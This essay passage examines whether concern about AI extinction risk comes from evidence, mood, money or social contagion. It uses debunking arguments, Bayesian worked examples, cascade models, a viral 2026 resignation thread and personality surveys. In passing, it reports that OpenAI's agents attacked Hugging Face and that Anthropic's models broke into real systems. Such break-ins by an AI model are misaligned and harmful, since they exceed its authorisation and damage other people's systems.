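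People also don't always know their own motives. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but about 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, none of the shoppers mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

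Perhaps the mood of early 2023 influenced Hinton as the position of the stockings influenced the shoppers. He would still have sincerely talked about backpropagation, so his own account can't rule this out. But the shoppers could not have given a good reason for preferring one pair, because the pairs were identical. Hinton's reasons are claims about how networks learn, and other researchers can check them whatever led him to make them.

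### When a belief's origin counts against it

The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing by a fire, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was not evidence about benzene, but benzene is a ring, and chemists believe this because of later experiments. Rejecting the ring structure because the idea came from a dream would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

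Learning what caused a belief can remove the justification for it, even if the belief is true, so believers who call the psychology of the concern irrelevant are too quick to dismiss it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Suppose a man learns that somebody slipped him this pill and that he has no other source for the belief. He should stop relying on the belief until he has looked up the battle, even though he will find that Napoleon did lose.

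Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the general form of a debunking argument in "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" (2011):

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process is "off-track", which means that it does not track whether the belief is true.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

Kahane was writing mainly about morality and evolution, but his form of argument also fits Valentine's account of shared dread. A critic who shows that dread explains why people believe in the danger has established only the first premise. To establish the second, the critic must show that dread would have produced the same belief if AI were harmless. A critic who establishes both has shown that the belief is unjustified, but would need further argument to show that it is false.

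People can accept the second premise too quickly, because a cause that looks irrational may work through a reliable process. For example, a woman whose mother died of melanoma worries about every mole, so she sees a dermatologist, who does a biopsy and finds a melanoma. She would not believe she was ill without the fear, but the biopsy would have been negative if the mole had been harmless. Anxiety about AI could work the same way if it leads people to read technical papers that calmer people skip. It could also lead them to misread those papers, and only then would it be off-track.

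Roger White, a philosopher at MIT, doubts that learning the causes of a belief gives someone much reason, on its own, to question it. "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010) examines several ways it might. One is by showing that the person would hold the belief even if it were false, but this is also true of many sensible beliefs. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in a block of flats and believes that it has landed in the basement. He would believe this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, but his belief is still reasonable because bags rarely snag.

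White thinks that stories about what caused a belief often trouble people simply because they draw attention to disagreement. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford, noticed that most colleagues of his generation who had also studied there accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it. On White's view, Cohen should worry because able philosophers disagree with him, which he could have known without thinking about where he studied. Likewise, a researcher who fears AI might have been calm if she had joined a different laboratory. The calm people in that laboratory are a reason for her to check her views, whether or not she nearly worked there.

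Katia Vavova gives the causes of belief a larger role. Her paper "Irrelevant Influences" (2018) is about factors that affect what people believe but have no bearing on whether it is true. She argues that learning of such an influence should lower people's confidence to the extent that it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't assume an answer to the disputed question. She rejects the stronger rule that people should give up any belief whose reliability they can't independently establish, because they would have to give up almost all their beliefs.

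By her standard, telling someone "you only believe that because you joined LessWrong" is not enough to give them a good reason for doubt. If LessWrong's older forecasts about technology were usually too alarming, that would give members a good independent reason, because anyone can check old forecasts without first settling whether AI will kill everyone. Neither critics nor members can assume that their own view of AI is right when they argue about whether LessWrong's judgement is reliable.

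### How far debunking should move an estimate

Suppose a reader has studied the arguments and puts the chance that the risk is real at 10%. She then learns that many experts are alarmed, which she thinks is three times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, she should multiply her odds by three. Odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, and her estimate rises to 25%.

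We can get the same answer by counting. The risk is real in 100 of 1,000 imaginary worlds. If experts raise the alarm in 60% of those 100 worlds and in 20% of the other 900, 60 worlds have a true alarm and 180 have a false one. The reader knows she is in one of these 240 worlds, and the risk is real in a quarter of them.

A critic convinces her that the experts' alarm comes from mood and money, and that they would raise it equally often whether or not the danger was real. If they raise it 40% of the time, they do so in 40 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 360 of the 900 safe ones, so 10% of the alarms are true. The table adds two other possibilities.

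| What the reader thinks of the alarm | Chance of alarm if the risk is real | Chance of alarm if it isn't | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly informed | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Partly a product of mood and money | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| Unrelated to the risk | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Likelier when there is no risk | 20% | 60% | 4% |

Completely debunking the experts' alarm removes the 15 points she had added because of it and returns her to the estimate she had reached from the arguments. The alarm could lower her estimate further only if she thought it was evidence against the risk. It could be, since companies might silence staff who found a real danger and encourage talk of imaginary ones. But a critic would have to argue for this separately, and even then her estimate would not be zero.

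Social influence also affects how much evidence a long list of alarmed experts provides. Suppose the first expert's alarm has brought a reader's estimate of the risk to 25%, and each further expert who became alarmed independently should triple her odds. A second would raise her estimate to 50%, and a third to 75%. But if the second and third merely copied the first, her estimate should stay at 25%, however eminent they were. In practice experts read the same papers and talk to one another, so the weight of a list usually falls somewhere between these extremes.

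A critic can object that the 10% is unreliable too. The reader may have found the arguments persuasive partly because worried people wrote most of what she read, and donors paid for much of it. That's fair, and she should look for the best objections and see whether they change her estimate. But her doubts about the 10% give her no reason to replace it with zero, which is also an estimate and would have to be based on facts about machines.

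Readers who had never studied the arguments and worried only because Hinton did should change their views more. Once they stop trusting him, they have to go back to what they would have thought if they had never heard of him, which they may not know.

### The causes of unconcern

People who take the danger seriously have long offered psychological explanations for why others don't. In 1950 Turing listed objections to the idea of thinking machines. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so people should hope such machines were impossible. He thought intellectuals were especially prone to it because they valued thinking so highly, and that they needed consolation more than refutation.

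Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is among the most pessimistic people in the field, has compiled a much longer list of causes. One is that people whose salary, reputation and stock options depend on building AI freely will find it hard to accept that AI may be unsafe. He compares the industry to tobacco companies that denied the dangers of smoking. He also quotes Seth Baum, another researcher on catastrophic risks, who suggests that people may reject the prospect of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of worth.

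Optimism bias, another item on the list, explains calm about AI less well. Yampolskiy defines it as the tendency to think that you personally face a smaller risk than you do. People who underestimate their own chance of a heart attack can still believe that heart attacks kill many others, but nobody can expect to survive human extinction. A more general expectation that things will turn out all right could still make people calm about AI.

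Ng and others use money to explain why the industry proclaims the danger. But if a salary can explain why someone believes in the danger or why they dismiss it, we can't tell from a person's high pay which way it has biased them.

Yampolskiy also makes the mistake that believers accuse their critics of making. He puts Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, in a class of "professional skeptics" who are predisposed to question everything. Yet the remark he quotes from Shermer is an argument, and Shermer's membership of a sceptics' society has no bearing on whether it is right. Shermer says that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events and fail if any link fails. With five links, each with an even chance of holding, the probability of doom would be about 3%. A believer could reply that several different chains lead to disaster, or that some links are much more likely to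 hold.

Yampolskiy also compares some of the lack of concern about AI risk to climate change denial. But he concedes that doubt about superintelligence is more reasonable than doubt about existing systems, because nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist.

The wish for a normal life may be a stronger influence than any of these. A woman with a mortgage and a child starting school would have to rethink a great deal if she took a 20% chance of extinction seriously, and her friends would tire of hearing about it. Other people's calm can also be persuasive. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky has used this experiment to argue that people can overlook the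 danger of AI because nobody around them looks worried.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has applied the same kind of reasoning to people who welcome the prospect of AI replacing humanity. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is about the belief that this will happen and that it is desirable, heroic or inevitable. Kulveit considers the belief false and dangerous, but he mainly tries to explain why it spreads.

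He starts with people who build AI. Most of them know the arguments for the danger, and they also want to see themselves as heroes. They may be sad about becoming obsolete, dread the end of the world and want to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned that technology usually makes life better. These thoughts conflict, and psychologists call the resulting discomfort cognitive dissonance. An idea that relieves it has an advantage whether or not it is true. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, called future machines humanity's "mind children", which makes being replaced by them sound like leaving an inheritance to our children.

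Milder ideas can bring relief too. Kulveit's examples include "the risk is not that high" and the idea that it is better for the good guys to build human-level AI. In 2023, Hinton told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

Kulveit expects this pressure to be strongest among people who are socially closest to the development of human-level AI. But more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies signed the letter of July 2026, so many people near the work resist the pressure or never feel it. If it were decisive, the staff of these companies should be among the least worried people in the debate.

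One reader of the essay doubted that successionists start from dread, and thought that most had never considered that progress might go badly. Another wondered whether a very high p(doom) might be the comfortable belief. Someone who is sure that humanity is finished can't be hurt much by more bad news, and needn't fear that everything depends on his own efforts. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested a different attraction, the feeling of having a secret and important insight. So dissonance and flattery can explain alarm about AI as readily as calm.

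Kulveit accepted part of this. He has similar worries about how ideas of doom spread, and he said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of the ideology. If he is right, such explanations will weaken true beliefs as well as false ones, so a reader who finds one persuasive should be careful not to conclude that the belief is false.

### Whether the causes cancel out

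The sociologist David Bloor made this even-handedness a rule in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), where he held that the same types of cause should explain both true and false beliefs. A historian who explains Isaac Newton's physics by the evidence and his alchemy by his personality breaks the rule. So does a writer who looks for the psychological roots of Hinton's fear but assumes LeCun's calm needs no explanation. Bloor wanted sociologists to apply the rule to their own work as well, so critics of doomerism should expect their theory to have social causes too.

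The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that some beliefs have better causes than others. A traveller who thinks the train leaves at nine because she read the timetable has a better basis for her belief than one who dreamed it. Laudan is right, but researchers can still begin an inquiry by following Bloor's rule and looking for causes on both sides. They may well find that one side's beliefs have better causes.

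Some believers answer the charge that they are anxious by calling their critics complacent. This is a poor defence, because bias in the critics doesn't make the believers' judgment more reliable. If both sides are biased, that is a reason to trust both less and examine the evidence directly.

The more each man had drunk, the less they should trust him. Suppose the reader who began at 10% hears from two groups of experts, one alarmed and one calm. If the alarm is three times as likely when the risk is real, and the calm is three times as likely when it isn't, the two cancel and she stays at 10%. She then learns that mood and money have affected the alarmed experts so much that their alarm is only one and a half times as likely when the risk is real. If the calm experts were unaffected, her estimate falls to about 5%. If mood and money had instead affected only the calm experts, to the same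 degree, it would rise to about 18%.

Evidence about psychology can therefore justify lowering one's estimate of the risk, even if both worry and calm have psychological explanations, provided it shows that worried experts are worse judges than calm ones. A critic who has studied only the worried experts can't show that.

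## Did the concern spread by contagion?

Critics who think the concern spread by contagion can draw on two well-known models of how beliefs spread. One is the information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. The other is the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more it is repeated. Either could lead sensible people to the same mistake, even if none of them was anxious or had anything to gain.

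### How a crowd settles on the wrong answer

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the first model in "A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades" (1992). Suppose two restaurants open side by side and one is better. Diners arrive one at a time, each with a private tip that is right 70% of the time. They can see where earlier diners are sitting, but not what tips those diners had.

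The first diner follows her tip. If the second diner's tip is for the same restaurant, he joins her. If it is for the other one, he has one tip for each restaurant, and we can assume he follows his own. Later diners can therefore infer the first two tips from the first two choices. When both diners sit in the same place, the third knows that two tips favour it, so she joins them whichever restaurant her own tip is for. The fourth diner therefore learns nothing about her tip from her choice. He reasons exactly as she did, and so does everyone after him.

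| First two tips | How often | What later diners do |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | All choose the better restaurant |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | The next two diners start afresh |
| Both wrong | 9% | All choose the worse restaurant |

The crowd settles as soon as a pair agrees, and it settles on the worse restaurant about 16% of the time. After ten diners, there is about a 99% chance that it has settled. In the 1992 paper, a diner with one tip for each restaurant tosses a coin, which raises the chance of settling on the worse restaurant to about 25%.

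A cascade of 101 diners, or of a million, is about as reliable as a vote among five. If 101 diners instead wrote down their tips and voted, the majority would be wrong less than once in 50,000 times.

Real crowds recover from cascades more easily than this. In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had students guess, one after another, which of two urns an experimenter was drawing balls from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible. But when Jacob Goeree and colleagues ran much longer sequences in 2007, the cascades kept breaking, because some people trusted their own draw over the crowd and so gave later players new information. A cascade is also easy to overturn with better information. Suppose a thousand diners have chosen a restaurant because of just two tips, which together give odds of about 5 to 1 that it is better than the one next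 door. A new diner whose own tip favors the place next door, and is right 90% of the time, has odds of 9 to 1 for that tip and should eat there instead.

### Reasons and verdicts

The diners go wrong because they see one another's choices but not the tips behind them. If each diner announced her tip on arrival, the tenth would have ten tips to count, and the group would become more reliable as it grew. It would help even if each diner only said how confident she was. A third diner who followed the first two against her own tip would say she was 70% sure of the restaurant, and one whose tip agreed with theirs would say 93%, so the fourth diner could work out which tip the third had received.

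Signing a statement, like choosing a restaurant, shows others a person's choice but not the reasons for it. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 gave no reasons, so a reader could not tell which signatories had worked through the argument and which had trusted Hinton. A p(doom) reveals more than a signature, although rounding it to 10% hides some of what a person knows. The essays on LessWrong reveal the most, and a model in which people don't explain their reasoning is a poor fit for a community that has argued in public for two decades. But long arguments prevent a cascade only if readers check them instead of adopting the conclusion on the assumption that somebody else has.

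It is easy to mistake copied opinions for independent evidence. Suppose ten newspapers forecast rain. If they relied on ten independent forecasters, each right 70% of the time, a reader who began with even odds should put them at nearly 4,800 to 1 in favour of rain. If all ten newspapers relied on one such forecaster, the odds should be 7 to 3. Likewise, ten people who fear AI because they read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* count as one, unless some of them looked hard for mistakes in it. A reader who checks the argument and could have found an error, but doesn't, adds evidence that it is sound.

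Double counting can make people too calm as well as too alarmed. Hinton, for example, already accounts for the views of calmer colleagues in his public p(doom), so averaging it with their estimates counts those views twice.

### Cascades that carry true warnings

The economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein described the second model in "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999). It starts from a finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Each news story about a danger makes examples of it easier to recall, so people talk about the danger more, which leads to more stories. Some people infer from others' alarm that the danger must be serious. Others privately doubt this but go along to avoid looking callous. Kuran and Sunstein also describe "availability entrepreneurs",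 activists who set off these cascades on purpose.

Kuran and Sunstein use Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside a buried chemical dump, as one of their main cases. Residents campaigned, television crews came, and from 1978 the government moved hundreds of families away. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of harm to health never matched the alarm.

The same process can spread a true warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans would damage the ozone layer. Many Americans stopped buying the cans, though few could have followed the chemistry and most were relying on the news and their neighbours. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The shoppers had good reason to worry, even if many worried only because other people did.

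As in 2023, a sudden burst of concern may also come partly from people who were already worried but had kept quiet. The largest burst so far followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon thinks he only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private. The colleagues who agreed with his post that evening are very unlikely to have caught their concern from it.

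### A thread with 170 million views

Coxon was a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he posted a thread on X from an account with almost no history. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The thread had over 115 million views by the next day (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), over 150 million a day later (Forlini, 2026), 169 million by 13 September (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026) and more than 170 million by 25 September (RedState, *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, 2026). About two thirds of the views therefore came within roughly a day, and very few after the first week.

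These outlets all took their figures from the same view counter on X, so their agreement shows only that they read it correctly. Fortune (2026) wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X can count the same person several times, and a view doesn't show that the person read the post, let alone believed it.

Lichtenberg compared Coxon's thread with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. According to a note at the end of the article, its research involved generative AI, so its figures need checking. The American Bazaar also reported more than a million views for Sharma's post. paddo wrote that Coxon's thread got 28 times as many views as Leike's post, which implies the same 6.1 million, but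 paddo may have taken the number from Lichtenberg and so may not be an independent source. Even if Leike's post had three times as many views as reported, Coxon's thread would still have had about nine times as many as Leike's.

Leike's post seems quite different from Coxon's, although Lichtenberg calls the two "nearly identical". Leike criticized one company's priorities, complaining that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises". Of the three, only Coxon told readers that they might be dead by 2030. If Valentine is right that frightening predictions spread further, Coxon's thread was better placed to spread than the other two posts.

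### Luck or organisation

Luck may explain much of the difference. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people listened to 48 songs by unknown bands and downloaded the ones they liked. Some participants chose alone. The rest belonged to one of eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could rank almost anywhere. One song came 26th among people who chose alone, first in one group and 40th in another. Coxon's thread may have succeeded partly through similar luck, such as who happened to be online that evening.

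Some critics doubt that the thread's reach was luck. Elon Musk, whose company owns X, said he didn't believe a post from a new and almost inactive account had ever done so well. The investor David Sacks, who led AI policy in the Trump administration until March 2026, pointed to how quickly advocates of AI regulation shared the thread. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter hostile to those advocates, gives a timeline in which three of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, shared it within 15 minutes. It adds that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had recommended more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's group in 2025. It also says that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post.

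Sacks also said that an acquaintance had seen The Wall Street Journal's story online 18 minutes before Coxon posted. L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?* notes that nobody can now verify this, because the newspaper has since updated the page. It adds that no independent inquiry has established that there was a manipulation campaign. If the story did appear that early, it would mean that Coxon had briefed a reporter in advance, as people who resign in public often do.

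Some of the spread was organised, at least after the thread appeared. RedState reports that Coxon told The Washington Post he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. RedState also repeats claims by the news site Pirate Wires that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence was trying to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September and had arranged interviews with Nate Soares in advance to coincide with the resignation. Coxon was asked on Fox News that day whether he had worked with any third parties and answered "Not at all," which was misleading if Pirate Wires is right. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the firm's clients have included both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, a fierce critic of the safety community.

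Ten friends and a publicist couldn't easily produce the 115 million views that Coxon's thread got in a day, though they could help it get noticed. The email about Coxon's interview dates from 9 September, when the thread already had most of its views. The advocates who shared the thread so quickly were also active in February, when Sharma's post reached about a million views. Well-known people outside AI safety soon joined in. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* quotes alarmed reactions from the investor Bill Ackman and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang.

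A suspected campaign can spread concern only if people notice it. X had blamed Chinese bots for the American backlash against data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that a Clemson University researcher looked at the accounts and found that most had no engagement at all.

### Colleagues, incidents and electricity bills

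Evan Hubinger's endorsement is a stronger candidate for contagion. Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied within two hours that Coxon was right. He also said that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction within a decade at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

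Coxon had claimed that AI could kill everyone and that the people building it believe this. Hubinger and Williams have first-hand knowledge of the second claim, so their support was evidence against the suspicion that this was a publicity stunt. Their support adds less to the first claim, because the three men had worked at the same companies, seen similar models and probably read the same papers. The endorsements may also have increased the view count. If it began to climb steeply only after Hubinger's reply, the reply probably mattered a good deal. X has the minute-by-minute numbers needed to check this.

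That summer's news may have mattered more. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, argues that Coxon's message was nothing new to insiders and drew wide attention because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In the week he resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems. There was no similar news when Leike and Sharma resigned.

Lichtenberg's preferred explanation, which has little to do with extinction, is that most Americans were angry about data centres by September. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Several pollsters found that opinion turned in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving, so he would have been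 slightly too early to benefit from the shift.

This could explain why people shared the thread, but it wouldn't show that they believed it. A man whose electricity bill has doubled may enjoy seeing an AI company in trouble and repost the warning without expecting anyone to die. X could test this by checking whether users near planned data centres were more likely to share the thread than similar users elsewhere. If they were, some of the apparent spread of extinction-risk concern was anger about electricity and land.

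The network of advocates was already in place in February, so the changes in incidents and data centres between then and September better explain the contrast with Sharma. But three posts are too few to show how much each factor contributed, or to rule out that Coxon was mostly lucky.

### The olympiad team

View counts can show how far a warning travelled, but contagion is a claim about why people believe it, which is much harder to establish. Coxon won medals for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2016 and 2017. Three of the six members of his team went on to work for AI companies. One of them, Joe Benton, also joined Anthropic, left its safety team in late August 2026, and wrote that "we may not survive this". Lichtenberg counts him among the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, although Hindustan Times reports that he had already moved to METR.

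The two team-mates resigned from Anthropic within weeks of each other and gave similar warnings. One may have convinced the other. Or they may have had the same habits of mind at 17, which led both of them to mathematics, then to AI, and finally to the same conclusion. Or the models they worked with at Anthropic may have alarmed each of them separately.

Coxon's history partly fits each of these. He read *Superintelligence* at school, and after university he spent time among rationalists in London. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, therefore calls him a "long-time AGI doomer" who belonged to an organised ideological group before he joined OpenAI. But Hindustan Times reports that a former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who wasn't especially vocal about safety, and that a friend tried and failed to talk him out of pretraining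 work on the grounds that it might endanger the world. Coxon says models were improving at mathematics much faster than he had expected. He may have got the idea that AI is dangerous from a book and the people he knew, and come to think it urgent because of what he saw at work.

The post *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* argues that AI progress and talk of doom feed each other. In the comments, one reader thought that early LessWrong had influenced DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Another replied that Legg had received a prize from the Singularity Institute and spoken at its 2010 conference, but that he had popularised the term "AGI" himself and seemed to have come out of the same milieu as LessWrong rather than learned from the site.

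The post also describes a cause that affects everyone at once. Yudkowsky wrote about the danger for many years, but he was invited to write for Time and give a TED talk only after AI had made large advances. The advances may have given editors better reason to take him seriously, or they may merely have made the subject fashionable, and the timing of the invitations fits both explanations.

### Contagious acne

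Researchers who study social networks have faced this problem with much better data. In 2007 Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler analysed 32 years of health data on 12,067 people. They found that a person's chance of becoming obese was 57% higher if a friend had become obese, and concluded that obesity spreads through social ties.

The economists Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher (2008) applied similar methods to acne, headaches and height, which people don't catch from their friends. Among the American secondary-school students they studied, all three appeared to spread from one friend to another. When they accounted for the surroundings that friends share, such as their school, the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

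The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas (2011) explained why the problem is so hard to solve, using the question parents ask about whether you would jump off a bridge because your friend Joey did. As with the vegetarian flatmates, Joey may have inspired you, or you may have become friends because you both love thrills. A third possibility is that the bridge had begun to collapse under you both, so jumping was sensible. For AI, the collapsing bridge corresponds to a danger that both friends can see for themselves.

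Knowing who became worried first doesn't show whether one person influenced another. Suppose half the people in a field are anxious and half are calm, and everyone's best friend shares their temperament. Each year, an anxious person who isn't yet worried about AI has a 20% chance of becoming worried, and a calm person has a 5% chance, whatever their friends think. Of the people still unworried after the first year, about 17% become worried in the second if their best friend became worried in the first, and about 11% if their friend did not. A researcher who didn't know about temperament would conclude that a worried friend raises a person's chance of worrying by about half, even though friends have no influence.

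Measuring temperament would help, and one study shows how much such information can change the answer. Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan (2009) studied how a mobile app spread among 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging service. They compared each user whose friends had adopted the app with a user who had similar characteristics and behaviour but whose friends had not. Homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, explained more than half of the apparent contagion, though some of the influence was real. Simpler methods had overstated that influence by 300% to 700%. But researchers can match people only on traits they have recorded, and nobody knows exactly which traits make a person likely to fear AI.

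### What data would settle it

A lottery can balance the traits that researchers fail to record. Fellowships that train new safety researchers turn away many good applicants, so a fellowship could choose at random among the applicants it found hardest to rank. The winners and losers would then start with the same mix of temperaments and follow the same news about AI. If the winners had a much higher p(doom) two years later, joining the community would be the cause.

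But fellows who join the programme meet new arguments as well as new colleagues. People also learn well-supported ideas from others, as most people who believe in evolution did. The programme could therefore give all its fellows the same reading and assign their desks at random, so that some sat among worried colleagues and others among calm ones. If the two groups then differed in how concerned they were, that would be good evidence that colleagues had influenced them. Testing how well the fellows understood the arguments and the objections could then help to show whether the worried colleagues had passed on information or mostly a mood.

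Social media companies could run larger experiments. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already voted, while a smaller group saw the reminder without the pictures. The pictures raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points. A platform could randomly vary whether users see that their friends have shared a warning about AI, and survey them a few weeks later. The survey would have to measure belief, because users may repost a warning they don't accept.

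Public posts alone can't show whether the concern spread by contagion. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analyzed 2,428 posts written between 2023 and 2025 on two Reddit forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. The study used language models to sort posts by theme and another program to label the emotions in them. Alignment and existential risk was the main theme of 146 posts, about 12% of those in the breakdown by theme, and fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risk. One of the study's broader categories, "social influence and risk amplification", is a label for what people wrote about, not a measure of influence between them. The method doesn't record who read whose posts or what the readers believed beforehand.

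Paid promotion makes contagion even harder to identify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were signing up content creators to warn their audiences about AI. Two friends who start worrying in the same week may each have watched one of these videos separately. To tell whether one friend alarmed the other, researchers would need to know what each saw and when. X and the other platforms hold much of that information for their own users, and Musk could release some of X's data if he wants to know how Coxon's thread spread.

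## Are worried people different, and what changes their minds?

Other researchers have studied individuals, using personality questionnaires, knowledge tests, and surveys before and after people hear the arguments. These studies can provide evidence about who believes a warning and why, which data on how far it travelled can't show. If temperament causes concern about extinction risk, anxious people should have it more often than equally knowledgeable calm people, while if arguments cause it, people should become more concerned as they learn them.

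### Nervous and lonely people

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano compared Americans' personalities with their opinions of AI. They recruited 402 US residents in June 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that participants completed standard questionnaires on personality, self-esteem, sociability and loneliness. They also rated statements about AI, and most disagreed with "I worry that AI will take over the world".

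Lonelier people and those who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as worry, tended to view AI's large-scale impact less favourably. Agreeable people, socially confident people and those who enjoy technology tended to view it more favourably.

Hedrih and the paper's abstract give the direction of these links but not their size. The links could be weak, because in a sample of 402 a correlation of only 0.1 is statistically significant. If neuroticism had that correlation with a negative view of AI, about 53 of every 100 people with above-average neuroticism would have a more negative view than average, compared with about 47 of every 100 people with below-average neuroticism. With a correlation of 0.3, which is large for personality research, the figures would be about 60 and 40. The personality test had only two questions for each trait, though, and such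 a short test tends to make links look weaker than they are.

The researchers had a randomly chosen group talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before the survey, to see whether this affected their answers. They couldn't randomly assign neuroticism or loneliness, so the links between these traits and worry could run in either direction. For example, expecting machines to take over may make someone enjoy company less.

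The wording is also a problem because neurotic people worry more about most things and are therefore more likely to agree with almost any statement that begins "I worry". This would fit Petrova's report of a study of apocalyptic beliefs, in which people who thought the end was near rated many kinds of risk as more severe. Agreeing with an "I worry" statement wouldn't show that neurotic people think extinction is more probable.

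A survey with different wording found much more pessimism. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reported that 47.9% of participants agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", a statement that doesn't mention worry. But 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 5% agreed that AI is both controllable and likely to cause human extinction. Many people agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, so neither percentage is a reliable count of people with a settled view.

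### What an anxiety scale measures

How afraid people are of a danger can differ from how likely they think it is. A nervous flyer may be frightened while knowing that hardly any planes crash, and a smoker may feel calm while accepting that cigarettes will probably kill him. The same can be true of AI, and most questionnaires on "AI anxiety" measure how people feel about it.

*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review by the psychiatrist So Hye Jo, describes AI anxiety as a stress response that can make existing problems worse, not as a diagnosis. The widely used Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale covers anxiety about learning to use AI, losing one's job to it, depending on it too much, and human-like machines. A translator who expects to lose her job could score high without ever having thought about extinction, and an AI researcher with a p(doom) of 30% could score low because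 he has a secure job and is comfortable with robots.

Jo found that AI anxiety was particularly high among retired people and people over 60, and lower among people who understood AI better. LessWrong's members tend to be young and to know a lot about AI, so the causes of high scores on these scales probably don't explain why those members became worried.

Some questionnaires that are meant to measure existential fear ask about job loss instead. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* treats answers about whether AI will replace human jobs as a sign of existential anxiety. Its published shares of people who agreed, disagreed or were neutral also add up to 159%, so they are unreliable. *Attitudes towards AI* introduces a better-tested questionnaire, the ATTARI-12, which combines people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour in a single score from aversion to enthusiasm. This score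 is useful for studying how people take to a new technology, but it could miss fear of extinction, because someone who uses a chatbot all day and expects future AI to kill everyone might score somewhere in the middle.

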